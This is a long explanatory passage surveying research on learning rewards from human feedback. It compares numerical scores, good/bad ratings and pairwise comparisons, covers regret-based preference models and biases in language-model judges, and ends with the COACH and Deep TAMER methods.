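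"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports one test of scores against comparisons, run without human labelers. In place of the simulated labeler's choices, the reward model received the exact total reward of each clip and was fitted to it by least squares. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robot tasks. On Atari, the two methods often performed very differently, but neither was consistently better.

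The simulated scores had no drift, generosity or careless errors, so human inconsistency can't explain why they did worse than comparisons on the robots. The researchers think they did worse because the rewards varied so much in size. Suppose three clips have total rewards of 1, 2 and 100. Least squares penalises the square of each error, so predicting 90 for the best clip adds 100 to the penalty, while swapping the predictions for the other two adds only 2. The fit therefore depends mostly on the exact value of the extreme clip and very little on the order of the others. With comparisons, once the best clip is predicted to be well ahead, a more exact value hardly reduces the penalty, and the close pairs matter more. On Atari, the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their signs, which removed the problem.

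The robot result is a good reason not to fit a reward model to raw totals by least squares, but it is weak evidence about human scores, because a person scoring clips from 0 to 10 could never produce the numbers 1, 2 and 100. The test gave scores an awkward scale, which may have understated how well human scores would work, but it also made them perfectly consistent, which may have overstated it. Later experiments asked people for both scores and comparisons.

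### Clips and single frames

The researchers also tested whether comparing clips worked better than comparing single moments. In the robot tasks, they cut each clip to a single step and kept the number of comparisons at 700. Performance dropped sharply, and they would have needed many more comparisons to make up for it. A comparison between two clips gives the reward model more to learn from than a comparison between two single steps. The drop wasn't due to people finding single frames hard to judge, because the answers came from the simulated labeler.

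Their observations of human labelers support the same conclusion. People needed time to understand a clip, so very short clips took nearly as long to judge as slightly longer ones. Beyond a certain length, judging time rose in proportion to length. Longer clips were more useful per answer but less useful per frame, and the researchers chose the shortest length at which this proportional rise had begun. These findings don't depend on whether people compare the clips or score them.

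### Why the labels had to keep coming

In another test, the researchers collected all the comparisons before the agent had learned anything, then trained it on the resulting reward model. The results were poor. In Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It then played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

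The reward model had learned only part of the true reward because its training clips showed only the kinds of situation that an untrained agent gets into. A beginner at Pong misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few winning shots. A reward model trained on such clips rates an endless rally as excellent play. A labeler comparing later clips of a rally and a winning shot would have chosen the winning shot and corrected the model, but this test had stopped collecting comparisons by then.

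For this reason, the standard method uses online labels, meaning that people keep judging the agent's current behaviour as it learns. About a quarter of the robot comparisons came from an untrained agent, and the rest came from later in training, at a gradually falling rate. On Atari, the algorithm kept only the latest 3,000 answers so that new behaviour would have enough influence on the model. Discarding old answers would also help if a labeler's tastes changed, as seems to have happened with Cobot's users, although the researchers didn't do it for that reason.

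In interactive shaping, feedback did not go out of date, because the trainer watched the agent live and judged its current behaviour. Recording the behaviour made it possible to collect feedback first and train afterwards, which is convenient, but the agent's behaviour can then change from what people judged. Scores collected in advance would go out of date in the same way as comparisons.

Even when people provide labels during training, their schedules can affect how a robot learns. The researchers attribute the Hopper robot's uneven progress to one contractor who departed from the planned labeling schedule.

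### Do people judge a clip by adding up its rewards?

The formula for fitting the reward model assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward. In 2022, Knox and colleagues argued that this describes people's preferences poorly. They proposed that people judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available behaviour, a shortfall they call regret.

Write V*(s) for the return that the best possible policy would earn from state s. If chance plays no part in the task, the regret of a clip is

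regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

Suppose an agent gets −1 for each step it takes to reach a goal, and starts 5 steps away, so V*(start) is −5. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal and ends 3 steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another, it takes two steps in the wrong direction and ends 7 steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so people would choose each one half the time if they compared summed reward, but would choose the first about 98% of the time if they compared regret. The 98% prediction seems much more likely to be right.

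The two accounts can also favour opposite clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit, and another of a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second contains any damage, so summed reward favours the first. When luck affects the outcome, their full definition compares the action taken with the best one available, regardless of what happened next, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

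To test the idea, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a grid, in which a van loses money as it drives, gains 50 dollars at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. They then analysed 1,812 preferences that 50 people expressed between short clips of the game. They scored each model by the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual preference. Lower is better, and guessing at random scores 0.69. The model based on summed reward scored 0.62, and the one based on regret scored 0.57.

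The regret model predicts people's choices clearly better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicts them very well. Regret's score of 0.57 means that it typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. A separate analysis supports the main point more directly. When pairs had the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started.

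Knox and colleagues also trained agents on these preferences. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model with between 18 and 90 answers, and both always did with about 180 or more. The summed-reward model needed a second batch of comparisons to do this, which the researchers had collected purely to improve its performance. Without that batch, it did worse than driving at random.

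Regret also has a theoretical advantage. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. Someone who judges only outcomes, and never makes a mistake, will prefer winning to safety and safety to losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their preferences don't show whether the agent should gamble. Someone who judges decisions will prefer the safe option when the prize is 9 and the gamble when it is 11. Fürnkranz and colleagues' comparisons involving cures and deaths ran into the problem with judging outcomes, and judging decisions would solve it, provided that the person knows the odds.

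### Why the wrong assumption often does little harm

If people judge by regret, a reward model fitted on the assumption that they judge by summed reward approximates the optimal advantage instead of the reward, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The optimal advantage is how much worse an action is than the best one available. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and all others have negative advantages.

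An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards will still learn the best policy. It will also learn quickly, because each advantage already includes the action's future effects, so the agent only has to pick the action with the highest advantage, as TAMER did. Knox and colleagues think this may explain why the summed-reward assumption has worked so well even though it describes people badly.

Errors in the learned numbers cause the problem. If the model gives the best actions numbers slightly above 0 and those actions form a loop, the loop is a positive circuit like those in Knox and Stone's reward models, and an agent that adds up its rewards may never finish its task. If the errors are negative, the agent may instead be too inclined to finish. In 1,080 simulated training runs, the choice between adding up the learned numbers and choosing the action with the highest number affected performance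 in 75. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which approach would do better from whether the most rewarding circuit was positive or negative and whether the agent ought to finish the task.

Christiano and colleagues largely avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes. For other tasks, Knox and colleagues suggest including clips that run past the end of an episode, with a reward of zero after it ends. In their simulations, this moved the value of the best action closer to 0, but not all the way to 0.

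The distinction between reward and advantage also matters for chat assistants, which developers usually train to maximise the predicted reward of the next response, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the prediction is an ordinary reward, but it is correct if people judged each response partly by where it was likely to lead, because the prediction is then an advantage.

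### What the 2017 labelers were told

The evidence for regret comes from people playing a delivery game, and may not apply to the labelers of 2017, who had unusual instructions. Christiano and colleagues told them to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only what they saw. For Atari, they added that it didn't matter how the agent had got into its situation. If a clip began just after the agent had died, labelers were to treat it as average play. Following these instructions is close to adding up the rewards in the clip.

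Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that such wording can affect people's answers. They asked some people which path they preferred and others which path had "better immediate outcomes". The second question moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly move answers towards regret. Each group had only nine people, so these results are tentative.

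Training people to use a particular rule had a larger effect, at least in the game where they learned it. In a new game, people trained to add up rewards still followed that rule more closely than untrained people did. But regret fitted the untrained people's answers better than summed reward fitted the trained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that untrained people tend towards regret.

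The 2017 instructions may therefore have led labelers to judge clips only partly by summed reward. Labelers of Enduro rewarded progress towards passing a car, which suggests that they were looking beyond the points scored in the clip. If they had judged clips by summed reward alone, as the method assumed, the agent would probably have learned less.

The tests of single frames, early labels and exact scores all used a simulated labeler that followed the rule exactly, so they show how the method works when the assumption that Knox and colleagues dispute is true. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts their criticism and simulates preferences only between whole attempts. If two attempts start in the same state and run to the end, and outcomes don't depend on chance, summed reward and regret rank them the same way.

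### What people believe about the agent

To judge regret correctly, a person has to know what the best policy would do. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) think this is too much to expect, since people often want help from AI precisely where they don't know the best course. They imagine a robot looking for treasure in a grid. A person who wrongly believes that the left edge connects to the right edge may prefer a clip in which the robot heads left. An algorithm that assumes the person judges regret correctly will infer that something valuable is on the left.

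Marklund and Van Roy instead assume that people add up the rewards in the clip and then add their own estimate of what will follow. The algorithm learns the rewards and the estimates as two separate functions, so it can attribute the preference for going left to a mistaken belief. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how people's preferences fit together, this recovers the person's real goal even when the beliefs are wrong. It also works if people judge by summed reward alone. *SP3O* (2026) takes a similar middle position, giving weight to the value of a clip's last state and action without assuming that people can work out regret.

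Marklund and Van Roy also cite the 2017 experiment as evidence that people anticipate future rewards, because the learned rewards gave credit for behaviour that leads to reward. But Christiano and colleagues observed this in rewards learned from 1,400 of the simulated labeler's answers, which compared clips only by the reward within them, so it can't be evidence about people. The Enduro result would have supported their argument better.

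In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, including Knox, (2025) propose another revision of the regret model. They suggest that people judge an action by what they think this particular agent can do afterwards. For example, a short road along a cliff is the better choice for an expert driver but a terrible one for a driver who swerves.

In their experiment, people compared clips of a simulated car driving quickly with clips of it driving cautiously. Beforehand, some had watched a video of the car driving well, some had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some had watched no video. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving. The difference was small but statistically significant, with 46 people in each group. Neither group differed significantly from the people who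 had seen no video. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence, so the result supports the theory only modestly. The crash video might have made people more cautious about driving in general, although those who saw it also wrote more critically about what this car needed to learn.

Dandekar and colleagues then simulated labelers with different beliefs about how often an agent's actions would go wrong. Accurate beliefs usually led to better agents, but not always. When half of the agent's actions were random, labelers who knew this trained an agent with an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labelers who assumed the agent was perfect. When only a tenth were random, the labelers who assumed perfection did better, with an average return of 3.11 compared with 1.47. The researchers recommend showing labelers representative examples of the agent's current behaviour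 throughout training.

If people do judge in this way, their comparisons can drift in a way that subtraction can't remove. A labeler who has watched the car crash all morning may prefer the cautious clip, then may prefer the fast one after seeing the car improve. The two answers contradict each other even though the labeler's goals and the clips haven't changed. A reward model that receives only the clips can't distinguish which answer suits the car's current driving ability.

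## Scores against comparisons: what direct tests show

Christiano and colleagues thought that people compare more consistently than they score, but they published no measurements of this, and the only scores they tested were exact totals from a program. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, measured how consistently people judge single clips. They showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. After each clip, half the workers clicked "good" or "bad" and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips repeated the first hundred in the same order, but the workers weren't told.

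### Judging the same clips twice

The last column of the table shows how often two answers would agree if a person picked every option equally often and at random.

| Type of answer | What counts as agreement | Average self-agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
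| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

How consistent the scores look depends on how large a mismatch we ignore. Three-quarters of the scores changed the second time, but it is harder to repeat one of 11 numbers than one of two answers. For exact scores, agreement was only 18% of the way from chance to perfect, compared with 53% for good/bad answers and 63% when scores within 2 points counted as a match.

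The chance figures are also too low for anyone who uses only part of a scale. A worker who gave every clip a 7, 8 or 9 at random would always agree within 2 points, and one who clicked "good" at random 80% of the time would agree 68% of the time. So these figures can't show which format is more reliable, only that people are inconsistent with both.

Workers rated the same clips in both halves of the study, so it also provides direct evidence of drift. Between the halves, 74 of the 90 workers changed their average rating by more than 0.5 points on the scale or their rate of "good" clicks by more than 5 percentage points. Some of these shifts would happen by chance. The typical good/bad worker changed 24 answers out of 100. If each change were equally likely to go either way, about 14 of the 45 good/bad workers would pass the 5-point threshold, but 33 did.

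Of the workers who shifted, 48 became more generous and 26 became harsher. The robot was no better in the second half, so they can't have been responding to improvement. Most shifted in the opposite direction to the strict rater in the earlier example of three clips. Good/bad answers also differed significantly between the halves for 15 of the 45 workers who gave them, compared with 27 of the 45 who gave scores. Part of that gap may exist because a small shift is easier to detect on a finer scale.

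Giving a number took no more effort than choosing good or bad, judging by the average time of about half an hour in both groups. But people used the numbers differently. On average, a worker's scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the other scorers, compared with 58% for good/bad answers. An algorithm that pools scores from several people therefore has to correct for more differences between them.

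### Adjusting scores to the person who gives them

Yu and colleagues designed STEADY, a method for making one person's scores usable whatever part of the scale that person prefers. It sorts the scores into a positive group and a negative group. It places the first 20 according to whether they are above or below the average, then adds each later score to whichever group leaves the two further apart. It weights that score more heavily the more clearly it differs from the opposite group. If a generous rater's scores run from 6 to 10, a 6 will probably count as criticism and a 10 as strong praise.

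The researchers tested this by training a separate agent on each worker's feedback using TAMER, Knox and Stone's method of learning to predict a trainer's signals. They ran each agent ten times on the real robot, where returns could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on scores with STEADY averaged 4.22 more than agents trained on good/bad answers. Agents trained on the same scores without STEADY did slightly worse than those trained on good/bad answers, by about 0.9.

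This result shows that the scores held useful information that TAMER could not use in raw form. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the finer scale, because nobody corrected the good/bad answers for generosity. Simpler corrections to the scores did not help. When the researchers counted a score as positive if it beat the average of the last 20, the agents did worst of all, perhaps because this rule treats some good moves as bad when the robot has been doing well.

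This study tests numerical scores against thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, both of which judge one clip at a time. Nobody compared two clips, so the study gives no reason to think that scores are as good as comparisons. It suggests only that anyone collecting ratings of single clips may do better to ask for a number.

### Ratings and comparisons from the same people

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), White, Wu and colleagues compared ratings with pairwise comparisons while keeping almost everything else the same. They used the same networks and settings as the 2017 experiment on three of its simulated robots. Each of 20 people completed two 30-minute sessions in random order, one rating single clips as good or bad and the other comparing pairs of clips.

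The reward model labels a clip "good" if its predicted total is above a boundary, and "bad" otherwise. The model sets this boundary so that the proportion of clips above it matches the proportion the person called good. The boundary is therefore lower for someone who calls 80% of clips good than for someone who calls 30% good. This corrects for steady generosity, much as subtraction does in a comparison, but not for drift.

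On the two tasks with a programmed reward to check against, agents trained on ratings did as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. On the third, a backflip, both methods worked, and the researchers thought the best flip from ratings looked more like what they wanted. People gave 14.03 ratings per minute but 8.7 comparisons, and found rating less demanding. Each comparison covers two clips, so they got through more clips when comparing, about 17 per minute.

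Each task had only six or seven participants, so a modest advantage for either method could have gone unnoticed. White and colleagues also showed everyone examples of good and bad behaviour beforehand, which probably helped the ratings more than the comparisons because it gave people a fixed standard that comparing doesn't require. Even so, the study is the best evidence in this section that deep networks can learn simple movements from people's ratings of clips, without comparisons.

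One of the researchers also tried scales with two to eight categories on a single task. Scales with three to seven categories worked better than those with two or eight, but the evidence is weak because the test used one rater and three runs per scale. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to give each step of a long scale a meaning.

People also make mistakes when they compare clips. In a user study from *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts chose the clip with less true reward in 12.8% of pairs.

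### How much less noisy a comparison has to be

Shah and colleagues asked online workers questions with numerical answers. Half of the workers gave the number itself, and the other half saw the questions in pairs and chose the one with the larger answer. The researchers then checked how often the numbers put two items in the wrong order. Five of the tasks had known answers:

| Task | Wrong order when comparing | Wrong order implied by scores |
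|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% |

The researchers conclude that people don't compare two items by estimating each and picking the larger estimate. If people did, the two columns should be about the same. Someone may have little idea how many miles apart two cities are and still be able to tell which of two journeys is longer.

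A lower error rate doesn't settle the matter, because each comparison also carries less information. Suppose that clip C is truly 1 point better than clip B, and that a person's score for either clip is typically off by 2 points. We want to estimate C's lead, and can afford to have people watch 100 clips:

| How people spend 100 viewings | Typical error in the estimated lead |
|---|---|
| 50 scores for each clip | 0.40 |
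| 50 comparisons, with the same errors as scores | 0.51 |
| 50 comparisons, with half the error in the difference | 0.27 |

With 50 scores per clip, each clip's average is typically off by 2/√50, or 0.28, and the difference between the two averages by 0.40. In the second row, people silently score both clips and choose the higher. They choose C 64% of the time, and 50 answers measure that percentage only to within about 7 points. The resulting estimate of C's lead has a larger error than the one from scores, because choosing discards the size of the gap without making the judgments less noisy. In the third row, seeing the clips together halves the error in each judgment of the difference. People then choose C 76% of the time, and comparisons estimate the lead more accurately than scores do. The last two rows assume that we already know how noisy people's comparisons are.

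*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), by Shah and colleagues, proves a general version of this. For both scores and comparisons, the squared error falls in proportion to the number of answers, so collecting more answers doesn't change which kind is better. That depends only on how noisy each kind is and how widely the true values range. The proven bounds are too far apart to give an exact threshold, so the researchers suggest trying both kinds of question on a few items with known answers.

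The researchers' data fit the theory. They estimated the true numbers from the answers of five workers drawn at random from each group. Comparisons roughly halved the squared error for distances, where they had been much less noisy than scores. For spelling mistakes, where comparisons had been only slightly less noisy, scores gave a marginally lower error. Comparisons ranked items more accurately in both tasks.

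The model assumes that errors are independent and average out to zero. This leaves out drift, so the model understates the case for comparisons when people's standards shift. It also concerns judgments of facts such as distances, and people may be better or worse at comparing the quality of two essays.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate individual language-model responses to prompts from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same responses in pairs, choosing one or calling them equal. They then treated the higher-rated response in each pair as the preferred one, and this result differed from the direct comparison for 59.4% of 500 pairs.

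Most of these conflicts were mild. In 45% of all pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, while in 14.2% the two methods picked opposite winners. But agreement was still poor, at only about 41% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected by chance given how often each method produced ties and wins.

One problem was that the ratings bunched at the top. About 80% were above the midpoint of the scale, and many were a perfect 7, which left no higher score for a better response. People also disagreed with each other. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting cases where only one side called a tie as half an agreement.

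People also seem to look for different things when they compare responses than when they rate them one at a time. In one case, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but people who rated the responses singly marked the dense one down heavily for not following the instructions.

The conflict carries over to judgments of the finished system. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses from a small chatbot. People judged the picks against the responses of an older OpenAI model:

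| How people judged the picks | Gain from the model trained on ratings | Gain from the model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are measured as the increase in win percentage over picking at random. Comparisons look twice as good as ratings when people judge the outcome by comparing, but no better when they judge it by rating. A benchmark made of comparisons may therefore favour systems trained on comparisons.

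*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a study from NVIDIA, found much closer agreement. Annotators saw two responses together, rated each one and then compared them. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference. This is partly because the researchers averaged several people's judgments. But the annotators also saw both responses before rating them, so their ratings were not really judgments of one response on its own, and people who have just rated one response above the other are likely to prefer it.

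Comparisons still added some detail. In 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one. Wang and colleagues also tried deriving comparisons from the ratings, as later work does with real-time scores, but reward models trained on these were worse than those trained on direct comparisons.

The researchers then trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model on each kind of data and tested the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and the one trained on plain comparisons scored 91.5%. The ratings did slightly better even though the test consists of comparisons and the researchers had helped the comparisons by dropping pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no preference. With carefully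 collected data, the choice of format seems to matter little.

### Irrelevant differences in a side-by-side comparison

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human judges, which has made it cheap to test both formats. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) began with pairs of chatbot responses that four open language models had already judged. They had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. The rewriting reversed about 35% of the verdicts when the judges compared the two responses, but only 9% when they scored each response on its own from 1 to 7.

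The researchers also paired responses of equal quality that followed every formatting instruction, changing only the style of one in each pair. The judges could call a tie but did so in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. When the judges scored the same responses separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases.

A seven-point scale might hide small but real differences as well as irrelevant ones. To check, Tripathi and colleagues had the judges evaluate pairs in which one response followed all the instructions and the other broke some of them. The judges usually identified the better response in both formats. When the worse response also sounded assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons but hardly changed for scores. Scoring could therefore detect a real difference with little effect from tone, at least where the criterion was as clear as a formatting rule.

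Putting two items side by side makes every difference between them easier to see. That helps when people estimate distances, where only one quantity matters, but with written responses it can draw attention to tone and length. The experiment doesn't show that people are as easily distracted as these models were.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern with two small OpenAI models. On a 10-point scale, their scores for the paired responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on average, and didn't significantly favour either side. When the same models compared the responses, they still picked winners, but often picked a different one when asked again. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that two equal responses will each win half the time, so these reversals are not a fault in themselves, but a single verdict doesn't prove a real difference.

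### Why it matters how much better a response is

The main argument for scores is that a comparison shows which response is better but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two versions of a chatbot that differ on three prompts. Version A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Version B is slightly better written on the other two, which is worth 0.2 each. Version B wins two comparisons out of three, although almost anyone would choose version A.

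No algorithm can always choose correctly from comparisons alone, and an example with two prompts and two developers is enough to prove it. Both developers agree that version A is better on the first prompt and version B on the second, so they give identical answers to every comparison. But the first developer cares more about the first prompt and wants A, while the second cares more about the second prompt and wants B. An algorithm that receives identical data has to choose the same version for both, so one of them gets the version they don't want.

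Whitfill and Slocum's proof assumes that people choose without randomness. Real choices are noisy and so carry some information about how strongly people prefer one option to another, but their example of spelling and medical advice still applies.

A response scored 10 out of ten need not be worth twice as much as one scored 5, so Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labelers said this took roughly 6–10% longer per pair than just choosing. The algorithm then adjusts its scores so that the difference between two responses matches the stated amount as closely as possible.

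The proposal adds a number to the comparison but doesn't go back to scoring behaviours one at a time. Labelers still judge pairs, so a labeler's generous mood still cancels out.

In one test, labelers judged responses to three prompts, one pair at a time, giving a choice and an amount for each pair. They then said which of two sets of responses they preferred as a whole. An algorithm that used the amounts favoured the preferred set in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for one that used only the choices. Because the labelers gave their overall verdict last, some may have added up the amounts they had just stated, which would inflate the first algorithm's result.

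The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full set of judgments, once with the amounts and once with only the choices. The two versions favoured the labelers' preferred response in 51.6% and 51.1% of pairs, respectively. When each pair was weighted by its amount, the version trained with amounts scored 56.7% and the other 52.8%. On pairs that differed only in style, the version trained with amounts did worse, scoring 55.6% against 66.7%. The method was supposed to make this trade-off, but the differences are small except on style, and the researchers give no margins of error.

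Trade-offs between people raise the same difficulty. If two users slightly prefer long answers and a third finds them unusable, counting preferences favours long answers by two to one. Whitfill and Slocum set this problem aside by assuming that only the developer's preference has to be satisfied. Stated amounts of money would not solve it, because the same sum means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum do put labelers on a common scale by dividing each person's amounts by how much those amounts vary, but this assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall. Cobot's designers made a similar choice when they gave everyone in the room the same number of votes.

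### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Offering several grades of preference is a less demanding way to find out how much better one response is than another. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could call a response slightly better, better or much better than the other. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out that merging "slightly better" with "better" discards information that people have already supplied.

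The grades have an order but no agreed numerical values, so the engineer has to decide how to use them. Wang and colleagues numbered them 1, 2 and 3 and tried two methods. One multiplies the usual Bradley–Terry penalty by the grade, as if the comparison had appeared in the data that many times. The other subtracts the grade from the preferred response's predicted lead before applying the formula, so a response graded much better has to lead by more.

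Suppose the reward model puts the preferred response ahead by 1, which gives an ordinary penalty of 0.31. If the annotator said "much better", the first method triples the penalty to 0.94. The second subtracts 3 from the lead, making it −2, which raises the penalty to 2.13. The faster the penalty falls as the lead grows, the harder a method pushes the model to widen the gap. At a lead of 1, the two methods push about equally hard. Once the lead reaches 3, the second pushes more than three times as hard as the first.

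On RewardBench, multiplying by the grade raised the score from 91.5% to 92.7%, while subtracting it made no difference. The best model was fitted first to the ratings and then to the graded comparisons. It scored 93.7%, compared with 93.0% for one fitted to the ratings alone.

Grades improved the reward model a little, but it is unclear whether they also make a better chatbot. Wang and colleagues tested this by training language models directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model trained on graded comparisons scored 52.9 and the one trained on plain comparisons scored 52.8, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

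*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) models the grades with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for answers that have an order but no fixed spacing. The algorithm typically estimates from the data how large a lead separates "slightly better" from "better", so the engineer doesn't have to assume the steps are equal.

Another idea is to infer the strength of a preference from how quickly people choose, on the assumption that easy choices are quick. *ResponseRank* (2025) tried this on a dataset of human judgments about chatbot responses, and it worked poorly. The annotators had also been explaining their choices and filling in other ratings, so the time they took may have reflected those tasks instead.

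Grading preferences by strength brings back some of the problems with scores. A rater's general generosity still cancels out, but people can differ in how big a gap they call "much better", and one person's use of the term can change over time. In the NVIDIA data, agreement between annotators on the direction and strength of preferences was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying answers and unclear pairs.

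Grading how much better one response is than another also leaves the zero point undetermined, since the better response can still be bad. NVIDIA's best reward model, which was last trained on comparisons, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark, and these were meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The model trained on ratings alone mostly gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. A developer who wants to discard every unhelpful response can set a cut-off on that scale, but not on scores learned only from comparisons.

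## Real-time scores with deep networks: from COACH to Pref-GUIDE

Some researchers kept training agents with live scores after 2017. A person teaching a physical robot can't wait 900 hours while it practises, and may have no simulator where it could practise faster. Live scores still had the old problems with timing, attention and changing standards. In 2025, Ji and Chen addressed changing standards by converting live scores into comparisons.

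### Judging an action against what the learner usually does

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge an action on its own merits or by how it compares with the learner's usual behaviour. They had people on Mechanical Turk train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Some people had a "bad" dog that walked straight across the green squares, some had an "alright" dog that avoided them by a roundabout route, and some had a "good" dog that took the best route. After every step, people gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50.

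The dogs weren't really learning. Each behaved as described for two rounds, and in the third they all took the roundabout route. The researchers then compared people's feedback on the first step of that round, which was the same for every dog:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward an action when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. This explains some of the drift in their scores, even when trainers are not bored or careless. As an agent gets better, an action that was once an improvement becomes ordinary and then disappointing, so trainers score it lower.

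MacGlashan and colleagues describe such feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value of the actions the agent's current policy would take in the same state. Suppose the bad, roundabout and best routes are worth 0, 5 and 10. Starting on the roundabout route then has an advantage of 5 for a dog that always takes the bad route, 0 for one that always takes the roundabout route, and −5 for one that always takes the best.

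The results fit this account only roughly. The alright dog's behavior didn't change, so the feedback it received should have been close to zero, but it was clearly negative and no higher than the good dog's. People may have judged partly by a fixed standard, since the instructions asked for the fastest route, or they may have lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving.

The researchers' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no reward model. Praise makes an action more likely in that state, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates improve the policy until no small change would make it better. A trainer can praise a half-right action at first and punish it later, or stop responding when satisfied, without disrupting learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement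 Learning* therefore classes COACH as guidance for the policy and TAMER as a replacement for the task's reward.

A test on a small wheeled robot shows why the distinction matters. A trainer used TAMER to teach the robot to move forward when it saw a cylinder and stay still when it saw a ball. For staying still, the trainer gave many rapid rewards that added up to a large number. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. TAMER treats each signal as the correct value for the action, so one small reward had pulled its high estimate for staying below its estimate for moving. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

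COACH also learned five behaviours on this robot, each in under two minutes. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and used the strategies COACH was designed to support. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) later added a deep network to COACH, which learned tasks in Minecraft from screen images and 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. In theory, the agent should choose its actions with some randomness, but this one always took its most probable action because trainers found it hard to judge an agent that kept mixing its actions.

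Comparisons only partly remove this kind of drift. The policy's average value cancels out when a labeler compares two actions in the same state, but it may not when the labeler compares clips from different stages of training.

### Deep TAMER and fifteen minutes of Bowling

In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues combined TAMER with a deep network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The agent saw only the two latest screen images, a total of 51,200 pixel values. One trainer's signals would have been far too few to train a network with that many inputs from scratch, so the researchers first trained most of it, without human feedback, to compress the images into 100 numbers from which another network could reconstruct them. The trainer's signals then had to train only the small remaining part, which predicted feedback from those 100 numbers.

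Deep TAMER also learned from each signal many times, whereas the original TAMER used each signal only once. Deep TAMER stored each signal with the actions the signal might refer to. Every 10 steps, it drew a random batch of stored signals and adjusted the model to fit them. Trainers sent a signal about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the program made about four updates from new signals and ten from stored ones. A 15-minute session produced roughly 1,000 signals.

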